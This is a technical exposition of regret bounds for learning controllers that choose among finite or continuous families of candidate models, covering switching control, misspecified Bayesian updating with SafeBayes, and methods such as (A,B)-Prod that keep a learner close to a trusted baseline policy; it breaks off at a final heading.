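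The next assumption is smoothness. A small change in the state can change a policy's action only by a proportionate amount, which excludes a thermostat that switches between fully on and fully off. Costs can't jump at a threshold, as they would if a safety valve burst at a certain pressure. The models must be Lipschitz with a common constant L, so a change in the state and input changes the predicted next state by at most L times as much. These conditions keep the state from growing without limit within a few rounds of a wrong policy.

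The last assumption, which control engineers call persistence of excitation, makes sure that the noise is informative. From any starting state, under any policy on the list and for every wrong model k, it requires

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|f_k(s_t,a_t) - f_*(s_t,a_t)|^2}{1 + |(s_t,a_t)|^2/b^2}\right] \ge \Delta\, v,$$

where v is the variance of the input noise. In the example with one input, Δ is 0.25 if b is very large. The condition fails for the earlier feed valve, because small disturbances around its low setting would reveal almost nothing. It also excludes problems in which each action tests only one hypothesis, and it was those problems that made the factor of N unavoidable for Lattimore and colleagues.

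Muehlebach and colleagues show that linear systems generally satisfy the condition with M = 2. For nonlinear systems, they prove that small noise is informative if the two models' predictions, or the slopes of those predictions, differ along the noise-free path. This result applies to one starting state and one policy at a time, so it doesn't give a single Δ for the whole plant.

### Why only the noise accumulates

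The proof begins by limiting how often the controller draws a wrong model. Let D be the difference between the true model's prediction and that of model k in some round. If we leave out the denominator, model k's squared error exceeds the true model's by $|D|^2 + 2\varepsilon \cdot D$. Averaging over the Gaussian noise ε gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta(|D|^2 + 2\varepsilon\cdot D)}\big] = e^{-\eta(1 - 2\eta\sigma^2)|D|^2}.$$

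This is the average factor by which the weight of model k changes relative to that of the true model. For a low enough η, excitation makes the average factor over block j at most $e^{-\eta M \Delta v_j/4}$. The noise schedule cancels the constants in the exponent, so after n blocks the probability of drawing model k is at most

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{2}{j} + \frac{\ln N}{j^2}\Big)\right) \le \frac{1}{N n^2}.$$

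There are N − 1 wrong models, so the probability of drawing any of them is below 1/n². In round t this probability is at most M²/(t − M)², so the expected number of rounds with a wrong model is at most 3M, even if the run never ends. With M = 2, that is at most six rounds, whether the list has a thousand models or a million. A longer list only requires more input noise at the start.

The next step turns these probabilities into a limit on cost. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the controller is using a wrong model in round t. A wrong policy can multiply V by some constant c in one round, while the right policy obeys the cost-to-go inequality. Combining the two cases gives, for constants A and B,

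$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})] \le (1 + c\,q_t)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_t)] + \gamma - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}_t] + A\,d\,v_t + B\,q_t,$$

with $v_t$ now standing for the noise variance in round t. The $q_t$ add up to at most 3M, so the factors $1 + c\,q_t$ multiply to at most $e^{3cM}$. Summing over all rounds then yields

$$\text{regret} \le e^{3cM}\Big(A\,d \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t + 3MB\Big), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \le \frac{8}{\eta\Delta}\,(1 + \ln T + M \ln N).$$

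Wrong models add a fixed amount of regret, and all the regret that grows with T comes from the noise. The noise has to shrink at about the rate 1/t, because at 1/√t it would by itself add regret of order √T. If it shrank as fast as 1/t², the evidence would stop accumulating and the controller might never settle on the right model.

### The limit on the learning rate

The theorem holds for any constant learning rate up to

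$$\eta \le \min\left\{\frac{1}{4M\sigma^2},\; \frac{1}{2ML^2b^2}\right\}.$$

At the Bayesian learning rate of 1/(2σ²), the exponent −η(1 − 2ησ²)|D|² is zero, as in Zhang's analysis of Thompson sampling. A wrong model's relative weight shrinks fastest on average when the learning rate is half that, 1/(4σ²). The extra factor of M appears because the rounds within a block depend on each other, and the proof combines them with an inequality that in effect multiplies η by M. The highest permitted learning rate is therefore a quarter of the Bayesian one for M = 2 and a tenth for M = 5.

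The other limit on η, 1/(2ML²b²), is needed for models that occasionally differ greatly from the truth but otherwise hardly differ at all. Such a model has a large average squared difference, but in most runs the data contain little evidence against it yet. The limit makes η smaller when the largest possible squared difference, 4L²b², is larger, so the average remains a reasonable guide to how fast the model's weight falls.

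A lower η raises the regret bound in proportion to 1/η. Each reading then changes the weights less, so the controller needs more input noise to gather the same evidence. If 1/(4Mσ²) is the lower of the two limits and the controller uses it, the schedule becomes

$$v_j = \frac{16\sigma^2}{\Delta}\left(\frac{2}{j} + \frac{\ln N}{j^2}\right).$$

For N = 1,000 and Δ = 0.25, the noise that the controller adds to its valves has a variance of 570σ² in the first block, so its standard deviation is 24 times that of the plant's own noise. By block 1,000 the variance has fallen to 0.13σ². Over 10,000 rounds with M = 1, the total is at most about 2,190σ² for a thousand models and 3,080σ² for a million.

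### How much the theorem guarantees

The factor $e^{3cM}$ makes the bound too large to predict how much regret to expect, although the theorem does describe how regret grows with T, N and Δ. The growth constant c is at least 8L²(1 + K)², where K is the Lipschitz constant of the policies. Even with L = 1 and policies that ignore the state (K = 0), c is at least 8, so for M = 2 the factor is at least e⁴⁸, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

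The proof also has a gap in the first few blocks. The excitation condition must hold at every noise level, but its left side can never exceed 4L²b² if the models agree at zero. In the first block, the theorem's limits on η make Δv at least 8L²b²(2 + ln N), which for 1,000 models is about 18 times that maximum. The condition therefore cannot hold there, and it remains impossible to meet for six blocks. The bound still grows logarithmically with T, because the noise later falls to a level at which the condition can hold. Its dependence on N is less certain, because if the controller takes longer to find the right model, it spends more rounds using wrong ones, and the bound depends exponentially on the number of those rounds. An appendix removes the maximum by dropping the denominator in the score, but its limit on η then depends on the initial noise.

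When some models are nearly identical, Δ is tiny and the bound becomes very large. A controller can then stop trying to separate models that are closer than some chosen Δ. It may settle on a neighbour of the true model and lose up to about Δ per round, for a total of order

$$T\Delta + \frac{d \ln N}{\Delta}.$$

This is smallest when Δ is about √(d ln N/T), which gives regret of order √(dT ln N). For one input, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 models, that means ignoring differences below about 0.026. Muehlebach and colleagues mention this version in a footnote and derive it from their results for infinite model classes. It also assumes that the policy for a neighbouring model works almost as well on the true plant.

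They also give a lower bound of order d ln N, which holds because ordinary online regression is a special case of the problem. This bound contains neither T nor Δ, so it supports the dependence on d and N but leaves open whether the regret has to grow with ln T and 1/Δ.

### The experiments

The controller seems to perform much better in the appendix's simulations than the constants in the bounds suggest. One simulated plant has 20 state variables and five inputs, each of which takes several rounds to affect the last variable in its chain. The candidate models vary every coefficient by up to 20% plus 0.1, so some are unstable without control. With η = 10 and M = 2, the controller came close to the best long-run performance in 20 to 25 rounds. Muehlebach and colleagues also increased the number of candidate models from 10 to 10,000, with 40 runs for each number tested. The regret levelled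 off after a short initial phase in every case. The formula for the initial noise variance gives 0.5 for 10 models and 1.2 for 10,000. It uses a fixed coefficient, equivalent to setting Δ = 2, so the experiments do not show how to handle an unknown Δ.

In the other experiment, the controller swung up a pendulum on a moving cart, using 500 models with masses and lengths within 20% of the nominal values. None of the models matched the true dynamics exactly. The controller estimated the pendulum's length to within 5%, and its weights settled after 80 to 100 rounds. The swing-up took about 40 rounds (0.8 seconds) longer than with the true dynamics according to the text, or about 20 rounds longer according to the plot's caption. One step of computation took 60 milliseconds, three times as long as a round, although the code was not optimised. Nearly all of that time went into planning for the sampled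 model, so adding more models would hardly have slowed the controller down.

### Choosing among controllers instead of models

Control engineers have worked with finite lists of candidate models for decades. In multiple-model adaptive control, a supervisor runs several models in parallel and uses the controller designed for the model with the smallest accumulated error. Most of this research is about whether the plant eventually becomes stable, not how well the controller performs before then. *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control* (2023) measures regret for a finite list of linear models under worst-case disturbances. It compares the adaptive controller with one that knows the correct model, and notes that the adaptive controller can never suppress disturbances as well.

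Muehlebach and colleagues contrast their logarithm with the N^(1/3) or worse of switching control, in which the list contains controllers and need not contain any models. The comparison is accurate, but the two problems are different. Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023), in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*, assume that the learner knows neither the plant nor how its candidate controllers work, and sees only the cost of the controller in use. Some candidates may even destabilise the plant. The regret bound is of order

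$$N^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + e^{O(m)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of candidates that fail the stability requirement. For N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the first term is about 4,640.

The first term comes from limited feedback. The learner has to keep each controller for a block of τ rounds, because the early costs still reflect the previous controller. Each of the T/τ changes adds a roughly constant amount to the regret, and learning from the costs of one controller at a time adds about √(NTτ). The total from the changes equals the total from learning when τ = (T/N)^(1/3), and each is then N^(1/3)T^(2/3).

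The exponential term comes from the unstable controllers. Li and colleagues drop a controller as soon as the state fails to shrink at a known rate towards the level of the disturbances. The learner can't identify an unstable controller without trying it, and several in a row can each multiply the state. In the bound, each one multiplies it by at least 2, so ten allow growth by a factor of at least 1,000. In simulated quadrotor flights with 81 candidates, the method did worse at first than an older rule that stops at the first stable controller it finds. It did better later because the older rule never looks for a better one.

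When the learner can score every controller, the regret bound again depends on the number of controllers, N, only through its logarithm. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026) assume that the dynamics are known and that every candidate is stabilising, but let an adversary choose the disturbances and the costs. After each round, the learner works out the effect of the disturbance and simulates what each controller would have done. It then applies Hedge to the simulated costs, which gives regret of order √(T ln N).

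Switching can still cause instability, even when each controller is stable. In an example by Nakamura and colleagues, alternating between two stable controllers in every round multiplies the state by about 1.18 every two rounds, or more than 4,000 times in 100 rounds. The learner therefore changes controllers as rarely as the Hedge probabilities allow and keeps each one for at least τ rounds, with τ = 7 in the example. If costs differ by at most 1 and each change adds at most α, the bound becomes

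$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{4}\Big(\alpha + \tau + \frac{1}{2}\Big).$$

When α and τ are both zero, this is the ordinary Hedge bound. When τ = 7, the noise term is at least 15 times as large, so the best achievable limit is at least 3.9 times as high.

| Source | What is on the list | What the learner can score | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlebach and colleagues | Models, each with a policy | Every model | d(ln T + ln N)/Δ |
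| Li and colleagues | Controllers, some unstable | The controller in use | N^(1/3) T^(2/3), plus an exponential term |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Stable controllers for a known plant | Every controller | √(T ln N) |

Engineers who can write down 1,000 plausible simulators should prefer a method that scores the simulators. If they have only 1,000 controllers and no models, the logarithmic bounds do not apply. Nakamura and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work, because a learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't simulate the controllers it did not use.

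### Bounded states and safety

Muehlebach and colleagues also prove that if the cost grows at least in proportion to |s|², the mean squared size of the state, $\mathbb{E}|s_t|^2$, stays below a fixed limit in every round. This rules out a plant whose average deviation grows forever, which a bound on regret over T rounds would not do by itself. The excitation condition has to hold only for an initial number of rounds, because the probability of using a wrong model never rises afterwards.

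The limit can be very high, however, because it includes the growth constant c raised to the number of initial rounds. With L = 1 and M = 2, that power is at least 8^10, or about a billion. The plant may stay far below the limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

A limit on the mean square also does little to rule out rare extremes. Suppose the mean squared pressure deviation is at most 1, and the vessel cracks at a deviation of 10. The limit alone allows a 1% chance of cracking in each round. Gaussian noise makes large deviations much rarer than that. Muehlebach and colleagues note that one can therefore estimate the probability of an extreme state, although for arbitrarily late rounds they need a further assumption about the plant's long-run behaviour. The probability is still not zero, since Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

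Switching control has a similar weakness. *Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate* (2024) uses finite-gain stability, which limits the sum of the state's size over all rounds to a multiple of T plus a constant. A single large spike can fit within that constant. Nakamura and colleagues give a stronger guarantee that limits the state's size in every round, but only when disturbances are bounded, the dynamics are known and all the controllers are stable.

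A controller that is still learning the dynamics is most dangerous at the start. It draws its first model from equal weights, so with 1,000 simulators it has a 99.9% chance of applying a policy designed for the wrong plant. It also adds its largest disturbances to that policy. The theorem's assumptions exclude irreversible damage, such as a cracked vessel, so the bound covers only losses from which the plant can recover.

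## What if the true environment is not on the list?

None of the controller's 1,000 simulators will match the real plant exactly. How much this matters depends on whether one of them is close. If the engineers built the list by trying a range of values for each physical constant, the true constants probably lie between the values they tried, and a finer grid will bring some simulator closer. But a finer grid won't help if the plant has a leak that every simulator leaves out.

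### Covering a continuous family

Suppose the engineers know the plant's equations except for p constants. The possible models then form a continuous family, which the controller must represent with a finite list. The covering number at width ε is the smallest number of models such that every model in the family lies within ε of at least one of them. The packing number, N(ε), is the largest number of models that are all more than ε apart from each other. A packing of this size is also a cover, because any model farther than ε from all its members could be added to make a larger packing. A list of N(ε) models is therefore always enough to cover the family.

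If the constants lie in a ball of radius 1, comparing volumes gives a limit on N(ε). Draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each model in the packing. These small balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2, so for ε up to 1

$$N(\varepsilon) \le \Big(1 + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big)^p \le \Big(\frac{3}{\varepsilon}\Big)^p.$$

For four constants and ε² = 0.02, the simpler limit is about 200,000 models, with a logarithm of 12.2, and the tighter limit is about 53,000, with a logarithm of 10.9. A rough count is good enough because the regret bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm.

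Muehlebach and colleagues let the controller rebuild its list every M rounds. The controller starts the list with the model in the whole family that best fits the data so far, and adds models that are more than ε from all those already listed until no more qualify. It then samples from this list as it would from a fixed one. The list includes the best-fitting model because the true one is usually missing. In the proof for a fixed list, the true model's weight limits the weights of the wrong ones. Here the best-fitting model's weight can do the same, because that model fits the past data at least as well as the true one.

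However, the proof seems to need another step. The argument for a fixed list limits the weight of a wrong model named in advance, but the controller picks the model afterwards, choosing the one with the lowest error. Muehlebach and colleagues don't show separately that this model is close to the truth.

### How fine should the grid be?

For a controller with d inputs, their regret bound is of order

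$$T\varepsilon^2 + \frac{d \ln N(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from a term with ln T. The Tε² is the loss from using a neighbour of the true model. It contains ε² and not ε because a smooth cost curve is flat at its lowest point. If the best valve setting is 0.50 and the cost is the squared distance from it, a setting of 0.51 adds only 0.0001. This requires policies that are optimal for their models, which the theorem for a finite list did not. With other policies the loss could be of order ε per round, and the best achievable bound would then grow as T^(2/3).

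The other term is the finite-list bound with the gap Δ replaced by ε². When two models are ε apart, random changes to the inputs produce a squared difference between their predictions of order ε² times the noise variance.

The table shows both terms for one input, four constants and T = 10,000, with all constant factors set to 1 and N(ε) to its simpler limit.

| ε² | Models | ln N(ε) | Tε² | ln N(ε)/ε² | Sum |
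|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,025 | 7.6 | 2,000 | 38 | 2,038 |
| 0.033 | 74,000 | 11.2 | 330 | 340 | 670 |
| 0.02 | 202,500 | 12.2 | 200 | 611 | 811 |
| 0.002 | 20 million | 16.8 | 20 | 8,412 | 8,432 |

Refining the grid from ε² = 0.02 to 0.002 makes the list 100 times as long but raises the logarithm of its length by only 38%. The term containing this logarithm still grows 14-fold, mostly because neighbouring models become harder to tell apart rather than because there are more of them.

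The sum is near its minimum at ε² = √(d ln N(ε)/T), the same balance as for nearly identical models on a finite list. Since ln N(ε) is at most p ln(3/ε), the regret is of order √(dpT), up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of unknown constants squares the upper limit on the number of models but raises the regret bound by only about 41%. Muehlebach and colleagues also prove a bound of this order for a controller that samples from the whole continuous family without a grid, although the formal version requires p to be large enough for the given T. They cite a lower bound of the same order from online regression, so only the logarithmic factors could be improved.

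### The computing cost

A computer can run 200,000 simulators of a plant with four unknown constants. But one of the simulated plants in the previous section has 20 state variables and five inputs, which makes 500 unknown coefficients. At ε² = 0.02, the list could have up to about 10^663 entries. The regret bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only 1,527, so the bound remains manageable even though no computer could store a list that long. Muehlebach and colleagues say that their grid method is intractable in general, and present the theorem as a result about how much data a controller needs.

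Sampling from the continuous family is often practical. If the predictions are linear in the p unknown constants, the weights form a Gaussian distribution truncated to the allowed range. The controller can update it with on the order of p² operations per round, or 250,000 for 500 constants. In the simulation, this controller took about 60 rounds to come close to the best long-run performance, compared with 20 to 25 for a finite list. The plant's state also overshot further at the start.

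The theorem for continuous families also covers neural networks, but the controller can then sample only approximately, and it has to compute a new policy for every network it draws. The bound is also weak for large networks. With a million parameters, √(pT) is 100,000 for a run of 10,000 rounds. If each round adds at most 1 to the regret, the regret in that run can't exceed 10,000 anyway, and the bound is informative only for runs longer than about a million rounds.

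### Families without a formula

Sometimes the engineers don't know the form of the equations, only that the next state is a Lipschitz function of the current state and input, with constant L. To describe such a function to within ε, the engineers have to divide the range of states and inputs into cells of width about ε/L and give a value for each cell. With D state variables and inputs in total, there are about (L/ε)^D cells, and ln N(ε) is of the same order. For L = 1, ε = 0.1 and D = 2, ln N(ε) is about 100, compared with 13.6 for four constants. For the plant with 20 state variables and five inputs, it is about 10^25 at the same L and ε.

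Balancing Tε² against 1/ε^(D+2) gives ε of order T^(−1/(D+4)) and regret of order

$$T^{\frac{D+2}{D+4}}.$$

Muehlebach and colleagues state a smaller exponent, D/(D+2), but it doesn't follow from their theorem. With one state variable and one input, the theorem gives T^(2/3), whereas the smaller exponent would give √T. With D = 25, halving the average regret per round under the theorem's bound would take a run about 23,000 times as long, compared with four times as long if regret were of order √T.

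### When no simulator is close

Even if every simulator leaves out the leak, the controller still forecasts nearly as well as the best of them. The limit on the divergence from the truth, which was ln N when the truth was on the list, becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_* \,\|\, \hat p_t)\Big] \le \min_k \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_* \,\|\, p_k)\Big] + \ln N.$$

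If the closest of the 1,000 simulators has a divergence of 0.05 per round, the limit over 10,000 rounds is 507, of which only 6.9 comes from the length of the list.

A simulator that forecasts well can still recommend a bad policy. Suppose the feed valve's low setting gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the high setting gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the pressure rises in half of all rounds. Simulator X is right about the pressure and the low setting but gives the high setting a success rate of only 0.5, so it recommends the low setting. Simulator Y is right about both settings and recommends the high one, but it always gives a pressure rise a probability of 0.8. This error adds 0.22 to Y's log loss in every round, while X's error adds 0.37 only in rounds when the controller uses the high setting.

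If the controller tries the high setting in a tenth of all rounds, X's loss averages 0.04 per round and X soon has nearly all the weight. The controller then uses the low setting in the other rounds and forgoes about 2,700 in reward over the run. This much exploration would be enough to find a fully correct simulator if one were on the list, but here it only confirms that X is the better forecaster.

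Muehlebach and colleagues extend their finite-list theorem to a true system that isn't on the list, provided that one candidate is closer to the truth than every other by a fixed factor, in every state and for every input. This condition excludes cases like X and Y, where each simulator is closer to the truth in some situations. The benchmark also becomes the policy for the closest candidate, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this policy performs well.

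### Bayes' rule with the truth missing

Finding the closest hypothesis can itself be difficult. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) begins with two forecasters that match the earlier simulators A and C, which assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to a pressure rise. If the true probability is 0.5, the two are equally wrong. But Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four in A's favour after every rise and in C's favour after every fall. After 100 rounds, the numbers of rises and falls differ by at least ten in about 37% of runs, and the odds are then at least a million to one in favour of one simulator.

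If the true probability is 0.6, A is closer and will eventually win, but the evidence is much less reliable than Bayes' rule assumes. With learning rate η, each round multiplies C's weight relative to A's by a random factor with mean

$$0.6 \times 4^{-\eta} + 0.4 \times 4^{\eta}.$$

At η = 1 this mean is 1.75, even though C's relative weight shrinks in most runs. The mean is below 1 only if η is less than 0.29. If A were exactly right, with a true probability of 0.8, every η below 1 would keep the mean below 1. A learner with an incomplete list may therefore have to update more slowly than under Bayes' rule.

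In the main experiment of Grünwald and van Ommen, the learner forecasts a number y from up to 50 input variables. Its models are linear formulas plus Gaussian noise, ranging from one that uses no inputs to one that uses all 50. The true y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. But with probability 1/2, independently at each data point, y and all the inputs are set to zero. The models are wrong only in assuming that the noise has the same variance everywhere, since the true variance is zero at the points set to zero and 1/20 at the others. The learner's closest distribution to the truth has the correct formula and the correct average variance of 1/40.

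Bayesian updating with η = 1 nevertheless put most of its weight on models with many useless inputs. Until about 100 data points, its squared error was about three times the lowest possible. It then recovered, but recovery took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. When the noise was constant, Bayesian updating did very well with either number of inputs. Extra hypotheses therefore slowed learning only when the truth was not on the list. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many inputs Bayesian updating would never recover, but they haven't proved this for regression.

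The log loss did not reveal the problem, because by that measure Bayes' rule forecast better than the best single model. Its forecast is an average over many formulas that agree when all the inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere, so it is confident at those easy points and vague at the others. This resembles the true noise more closely than any one model can. But the formulas are poor, and the squared error is high. By about the 90th data point, the average was ahead of the best model by more than 30 units of log loss. Someone who believed the models and the starting weights would have given a lead that large a probability below e⁻³⁰.

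This can happen only if averaging hypotheses produces forecasts that no single hypothesis can make, which is always possible with a finite list of different simulators. If the data are independent and one simulator is closest to the truth, the learner eventually settles on it, but this can take far longer than one would expect from ln N.

### Learning the learning rate from data

Statisticians call the weights for a general η a generalised posterior. The SafeBayes algorithm, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, chooses η by trying many values on the same data. ("Safe" refers to wrong models, not dangerous actions.) In the main experiment the candidates were 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8). For each one, the algorithm goes through the data in order and adds up

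$$S(\eta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_k w_{t-1}^{(\eta)}(k)\, \ell_t(k),$$

where $w^{(\eta)}$ are the weights under that rate and ℓ is the log loss. It then picks the η with the lowest total.

S(η) is the expected loss of following one hypothesis drawn at random, not the loss of the average forecast. On average it can't be lower than the loss of the best hypothesis, so a low S(η) means that the weight is on hypotheses that are good individually. Scoring each η by the loss of the average forecast, as a Bayesian would, selects an η close to 1 and doesn't fix the problem.

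The difference between the two scores at η = 1 is the mixability gap, which AdaHedge uses to set its rate. A lower η makes the corresponding gaps smaller but lets the starting weights matter for longer. SafeBayes searches for the η that best balances these two effects. In a simpler example with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4.

In the main experiment, SafeBayes was slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the models were correct and far better when they were wrong. With the easy points present, it needed about twice as much data to reach the same accuracy, as expected, since half of the points contain little information. Raising the number of possible inputs to 100 hardly affected SafeBayes. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate η on data left out of the fit, also worked with squared error but failed badly with log loss.

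Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose an especially difficult example and that more research is needed on how often real data cause the same problem. The effect was weaker when the easy points varied slightly instead of being exactly zero. They recommend ordinary Bayes' rule when only log loss matters.

Others have since proposed different ways to choose η. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares several of them with SafeBayes. One criterion is whether each method's credible regions (the ranges of parameter values a posterior marks as plausible) are trustworthy without being too wide. A method can do well on this test without giving the best forecasts, so the right η also depends on what the learner needs the posterior for.

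None of this yet gives a guarantee for a controller. Grünwald's theorem for SafeBayes assumes independent data, but a plant's readings depend on the controller's earlier actions. The theorem also assumes a limit on how much the probabilities from different hypotheses can differ, which excludes even the Gaussian models in the regression experiment. It applies to the average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. A lower η also doesn't correct simulators X and Y, where the better forecaster recommends the worse valve setting.

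## Can the learner be kept from doing worse than a trusted policy?

Engineers who already have a working recipe for the plant may let a learner choose the valve settings only if it cannot do much worse than that recipe. The recipe is then the baseline b, and the learner's baseline regret is

$$R_{\mathrm{base}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\bar\ell_t - \ell_t(b)\big),$$

where $\bar\ell_t$ is the learner's expected loss in round t and $\ell_t(b)$ is the baseline's. A limit on this sum is a mild form of safety, because the learner may lose in one round and make up for it in another.

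Suppose the plant runs in separate batches, so a mistake in one batch doesn't affect later ones. Each of the N = 1,000 simulators recommends a setting for every batch, and afterwards the engineers can calculate the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, that each recommendation and the recipe would have produced. This is full information, so Hedge's regret limit of 186 over T = 10,000 rounds also applies to the recipe if it is on the list. But a learner that always used the recipe would have a baseline regret of zero.

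### Why Hedge falls behind

*Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) returns to the sequence in which two hypotheses take turns losing 1. Over 10,000 rounds, each hypothesis loses 5,000, and so does any fixed mixture of them. Hedge with the best learning rate for N = 2, 0.024, loses about 29 more because it reacts to noise. This excess is 0.29√T, so it reaches 294 over a million rounds.

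A large starting weight on the baseline barely helps. Suppose the baseline is one of the two hypotheses and starts with 99% of the weight. An adversary makes the baseline lose for 195 rounds, until the two weights are equal. It then alternates losses between the two for 9,610 rounds, and makes the other hypothesis lose for the last 195. Both hypotheses have again lost 5,000, and Hedge has lost about 28.8 more than the baseline, compared with 29.4 when the weights start equal. The starting weight does not affect the noise term in Hedge's bound.

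Lowering η to 0.001 would shrink the noise term to 1.25, but (ln N)/η would then be 693 even for two hypotheses.

Even-Dar and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for any algorithm, such as Hedge, whose weights for two hypotheses depend only on the difference between their totals. Suppose one hypothesis wins every round, and the algorithm starts with at most half its weight on that hypothesis and takes ρ rounds to reach two-thirds. Its regret to the best hypothesis is then at least ρ/3. The weight rose by at least 1/6 over those ρ rounds, so it rose by at least 1/(6ρ) in one of them. In a second run, the adversary repeats the rounds up to that one and alternates which hypothesis wins, which adds at least 1/(6ρ) to the regret every two rounds. It then reverses the opening rounds so that both hypotheses finish level. If ρ is below T/4, the regret to the average of the two is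 at least T/(24ρ). The product of the two regrets is therefore at least T/72, so constant regret to the average would mean regret of order T to the best hypothesis.

They also prove a weaker result for all algorithms, that regret of order √T to the best hypothesis implies regret of order √T to the average. The constants are so small that, for an algorithm matching Hedge's best regret bound with two hypotheses, the lower bound on regret to the average reaches 1 only after about two trillion rounds. The theorem therefore rules out constant regret to the average in the long run but gives no useful bound for a run of 10,000 rounds.

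### Moving away from the baseline in phases

An algorithm can escape the trade-off if it accepts slightly more than √T regret to the best hypothesis. Phased Aggression, also by Even-Dar and colleagues, takes any learning algorithm whose regret never exceeds a known R and mixes it with the baseline. In phase k the learning algorithm gets the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{2^{k-1}}{R}$$

and the baseline gets the rest. The phase ends when the best hypothesis has gained a lead of 2R over the baseline since the phase began. The learning algorithm then restarts with twice the share, until it has all of it.

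During phase k the learner can fall behind the baseline by at most $\alpha_k R = 2^{k-1}$. When the phase ends, the learning algorithm is within R of a hypothesis that leads the baseline by 2R, so it leads the baseline by at least R itself, and the learner has gained at least $2^{k-1}$. The gains from completed phases therefore pay for almost all of the possible loss in the current one:

$$R_{\mathrm{base}} \le 2^{k-1} - \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} 2^{j-1} = 1.$$

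The regret to the best hypothesis is at most $2R(\log_2 R + 1)$. With Hedge as the learning algorithm and R = 186, this bound is about 3,200.

A run of 10,000 rounds is short for this method. Suppose Hedge and the best simulator both lose 0.1 less than the recipe in every round, so following Hedge throughout would reduce the total loss by 1,000. Hedge has 0.5% of the weight during the first phase, which lasts 3,720 rounds, and only about 2% by the end of the run. The learner's total loss is therefore only about 12 lower than the recipe's.

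### The Prod update

Prod, a close relative of Hedge, multiplies a weight by 1 − ηℓ where Hedge multiplies it by $e^{-\eta\ell}$. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) gives its guarantee for losses between −1 and 1 and η up to 1/2:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\ell_t - L_T(k) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(k)^2.$$

The noise term now depends on hypothesis k's own losses, and it disappears if they are all zero. Even-Dar and colleagues use this by measuring every loss relative to the baseline's, which makes the baseline's own loss zero in every round.

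Sani, Neu and Lazaric, in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, reduce the idea to two strategies, a learning algorithm A and a baseline B. Their (A,B)-Prod leaves B's weight alone and updates only A's:

$$w_t(A) = w_{t-1}(A)\,\big(1 + \eta\,(\ell_t(B) - \ell_t(A))\big).$$

The weights are not rescaled here, and the learner follows A with a probability equal to A's share of the total.

Subtracting the baseline's loss would change nothing in Hedge, since every weight would grow by the same factor, but it matters in Prod. If A beats the baseline B by 1 in one round and loses to it by 1 in the next, Hedge multiplies A's relative weight by $e^{\eta}e^{-\eta} = 1$ over the two rounds, while Prod multiplies it by (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η², so alternating losses move weight back to the baseline.

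The proof of the baseline guarantee is short. Let $W_t$ be the total weight, starting at 1. In each round it changes by the factor $1 + \eta(\ell_t(B) - \bar\ell_t)$. Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, adding up the logarithms gives $\ln W_T \le -\eta R_{\mathrm{base}}$. The total can never fall below B's fixed weight w(B), so

$$R_{\mathrm{base}} \le \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{1}{w(B)}.$$

A large starting weight works here, although it fails for Hedge, because there is no noise term. With w(B) = 1 − η, the limit is at most 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 for a run of any length.

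A's starting weight is then only η, and the learner can lose more than A while that weight grows. If the baseline's total loss is at most C, Sani and colleagues set η = ½√(ln C/C) and limit this extra loss to 2√(C ln C). For the plant with C = 10,000, η is 0.015 and the extra loss is at most 607. When A and B take turns losing 1, the learner loses about 0.7 more than the baseline instead of 29 more.

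The table compares the methods in the plant, with tuned Hedge as the learning algorithm. The last column assumes that Hedge is 0.1 better than the recipe in every round.

| Method | Limit on baseline regret | Limit on regret to the best | Gain over the baseline, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge alone | 186 | 186 | 1,000 |
| Phased Aggression | 1 | 3,200 | 12 |
| (A,B)-Prod | 1.4 | 793 | 720 |

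On these figures, (A,B)-Prod protects a recipe much better. It also allows B to be any strategy, including one that learns, such as control software that already adjusts itself. Sani and colleagues use follow-the-leader as B and AdaHedge as A, which guarantees a total loss at most 1.39 more than follow-the-leader's. FlipFlop, built for the same purpose, guarantees only that the excess is at most 3.73 plus 4.64 times follow-the-leader's regret, but its worst-case bound is better. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) applies (A,B)-Prod to auctions, where the bidder must stay within a constant of what it would have earned by always bidding zero.

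The engineers have to choose in advance which strategy to protect. In an example from *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019), swapping the two starting weights raises the regret from a constant to order √T. They also cannot protect two arbitrary strategies at once. Even-Dar and colleagues point out that staying close to both amounts to competing with the better of the two, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order √T regret for that.

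### COMPASS-Hedge

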